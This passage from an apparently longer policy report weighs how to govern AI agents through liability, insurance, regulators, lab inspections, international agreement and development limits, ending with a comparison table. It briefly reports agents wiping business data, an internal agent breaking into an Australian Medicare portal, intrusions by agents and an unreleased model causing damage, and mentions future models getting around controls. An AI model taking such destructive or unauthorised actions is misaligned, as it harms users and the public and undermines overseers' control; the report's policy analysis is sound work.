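The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for some consumer losses. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive also changes three things that matter for agents:

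- a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises from its later updates, or from its failure to provide a necessary security update;
- a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case;
- a court can presume a defect or its role in the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

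Most of the known failures would still fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Replit's customer and PocketOS lost business data, and the developer who received a $2,400 cloud bill lost only money. Summer Yue's emails come closest to qualifying, if they were personal, but the directive exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and that exemption might cover OpenClaw. Businesses must usually rely on their contracts or on national negligence law, which requires them to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but abandoned it in 2025.

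Proving what caused the harm is difficult because several companies may have contributed, as with HubSpot's Breeze. Rerunning the agent may not settle the question. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident, current models wiped the data in only about half the runs, so each side in a lawsuit could produce runs that supported its case. Good logs would help a court more than rerunning the agent would.

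Reasonable care is easier to judge when a product does one thing. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline denied responsibility for the chatbot's answers, but the tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make them accurate. The correct fare policy was on Air Canada's website, so the error was obvious. No comparable benchmark exists for how many test runs a coding agent needs or which permissions are too broad. Courts could use published advice, such as the joint guidance on agents, as evidence of what a careful company does. Voluntary guidance might then influence companies that no regulator inspects.

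Lawsuits have limits even where the law is clear. A person removed from a gym's waiting list is unlikely to sue, and someone whose data an agent copied may never find out. A start-up may also be unable to pay for a large loss.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could ensure that victims receive payment. Insurers might also require backups or narrow permissions before covering a company, and charge more for agents with broad access. They would then enforce some safety measures without a new government agency.

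To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many runs take place. Many companies also use the same few models, so one fault could cause losses at all of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If the companies' losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million in a year. But if every loss comes from the same fault in one model, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in 100. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive a year with $1 billion in claims.

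In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If insurers cannot absorb such losses, governments could cover the largest ones, as some already do for nuclear accidents. This would protect victims but could weaken developers' incentive to prevent a shared fault, unless developers paid into the scheme according to their risk.

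### A new regulator or industry self-regulation

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that the US Congress create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. It compares the current approach, in which officials keep applying laws written for other industries, to software that engineers keep patching instead of rebuilding.

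In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. After informal negotiations, officials lifted both restrictions within weeks. The episode shows that the federal government can act quickly without a new law, but outsiders had little opportunity to examine its reasons. An agency working under a statute would normally have to publish its rules and defend its decisions in court.

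The proposal would be hard to get through Congress, which has not voted on even a narrow bill to require safety tests. An agency that also covered competition and data protection would attract more opponents. It would also take time to build. The EU was still hiring staff two years after its AI Act entered into force. A smaller agency limited to the most advanced models could start sooner, but Ramzanali and Lenhart think rules for a few developers are incomplete, because AI also depends on cloud services, search engines, app stores and other markets that Congress has left largely unregulated.

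Some technology executives prefer a body run by the industry. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Such a body could probably pay technical staff more and update its standards faster than a government could.

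Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, while an AI version would have neither comparable laws to enforce nor a supervisor. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator of any kind was a flawed idea.

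States are already building part of this system. Illinois will soon require developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors, and California will begin approving organisations that verify AI risks. An auditor that depends on developers for income may hesitate to criticise them, so the value of these audits will depend heavily on who selects the auditor and who sees the results.

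### Models used behind closed doors

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models that companies do not release. The incidents of 2026 strongly support this. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and an internal agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring summaries of internal risk, but these depend on what the company noticed and chose to assess.

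Inspectors could instead visit a laboratory, examine its test environments and read a sample of its agents' records. As outsiders, Wijk and colleagues learned a great deal this way in six days at OpenAI. Developers could object that inspectors might leak trade secrets or dangerous capabilities, and that constant review would slow harmless research. Regulators could reduce both problems by inspecting on site and focusing on models with advanced hacking skills, since many experiments pose no danger to people outside the laboratory.

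National regulators also face agents that operate across borders. *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, by Signé and Yee Amezaga (Brookings Institution), argues that agents strain existing models of governance. In the Medicare case, an agent from OpenAI, an American company, harmed an Australian agency, which had no power to inspect the company. Australia learned what had happened because OpenAI eventually sent an email.

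### International agreement

Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common principles for AI, called the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

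Disclosure could be the compact's most useful part for agents. If it required governments to pass on reports of harm in another country, Australia might have heard about the Medicare breach within days of OpenAI's security team recording it, rather than a month later. A general promise to keep humans in control would achieve much less, because a company could claim to meet it with a stop button that nobody can press in time.

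The G20 works by consensus, so one large member can weaken or block an agreement. Britain's plan may also delay its own legislation. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.

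Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI. Unlike a statement of principles, it could check whether countries and companies keep their promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for nuclear material, is an obvious comparison, but AI would be harder to inspect. Large data centres are easy to find, but an agent's misconduct may appear only in a company's private logs, so the body would need access to those logs or to the company's staff.

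US opposition is the largest obstacle to international control of AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Other countries could still share incident reports and set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, but they would need the company's consent or the US government's help to inspect an American laboratory.

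### Limits on development

Some campaigners want to stop or slow the development of more capable models. August reports that in July 2026 the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel Prize winners called for a global slowdown, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies later asked the US government to prepare a way to pause development if necessary. A pause would give researchers time to improve methods of control before models become harder to contain.

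August thinks a pause is unlikely because stopping first would put any company or country at a disadvantage. OpenAI did pause some training on its own in August and September, which shows that a company can stop for a while. But a temporary pause after an embarrassing failure is much easier to accept than an indefinite one that competitors may ignore.

A court could limit AI development before Congress acts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. They also cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

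Those warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but the nonprofits face several obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property. The court would also have to define "most advanced", decide what evidence of safety would allow work to resume, and supervise research that few judges understand. Even if the nonprofits won completely, other developers, including those in China, could continue.

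A halt to development would not fix the agents that companies already sell. Replit's agent, Kiro and the Cursor agent caused damage using existing models and excessive permissions. Limits on development mainly address the danger that future models will get around controls that work today.

### Which failures each proposal could have affected

The table assumes that companies would have followed the rules, which voluntary guidance cannot ensure.

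| Proposal | Failures it could have prevented or reduced | Failures it could have exposed sooner | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on companies that use agents | Replit, Kiro and PocketOS, through narrower permissions, separate backups and enforced approval; the cloud bill, through a spending limit | The cloud bill, through regular review | Harm from tasks that seemed low-risk, such as the gym booking |
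| Identifiers, registers and logs | PocketOS, if the key had expired | The gym booking, if the agent had used a public identifier | Agents that use stolen keys or carry no identifier |
| Incident reporting | The Hugging Face attack, if a regulator had acted on the warnings in May or June | The Medicare breach and the university's near miss | Failures that nobody notices |
| Liability and insurance | Replit and PocketOS, if their suppliers had faced the full cost and added safeguards | Disputed cases in which a court orders disclosure | Business losses outside the EU directive, and victims who do not know about the harm |
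| Expert agency with access to laboratories | The Hugging Face attack, if inspectors had found the weak test environment | OpenAI's early warnings and the intrusions by Anthropic's agents | Ordinary failures at companies too small to inspect |
| International agreement | Few of the known cases directly | The Medicare breach, through reports between governments | Countries that refuse to join |
| A halt to advanced development | The Hugging Face attack, if it had begun before OpenAI trained the research model | None directly | Agents already on sale |
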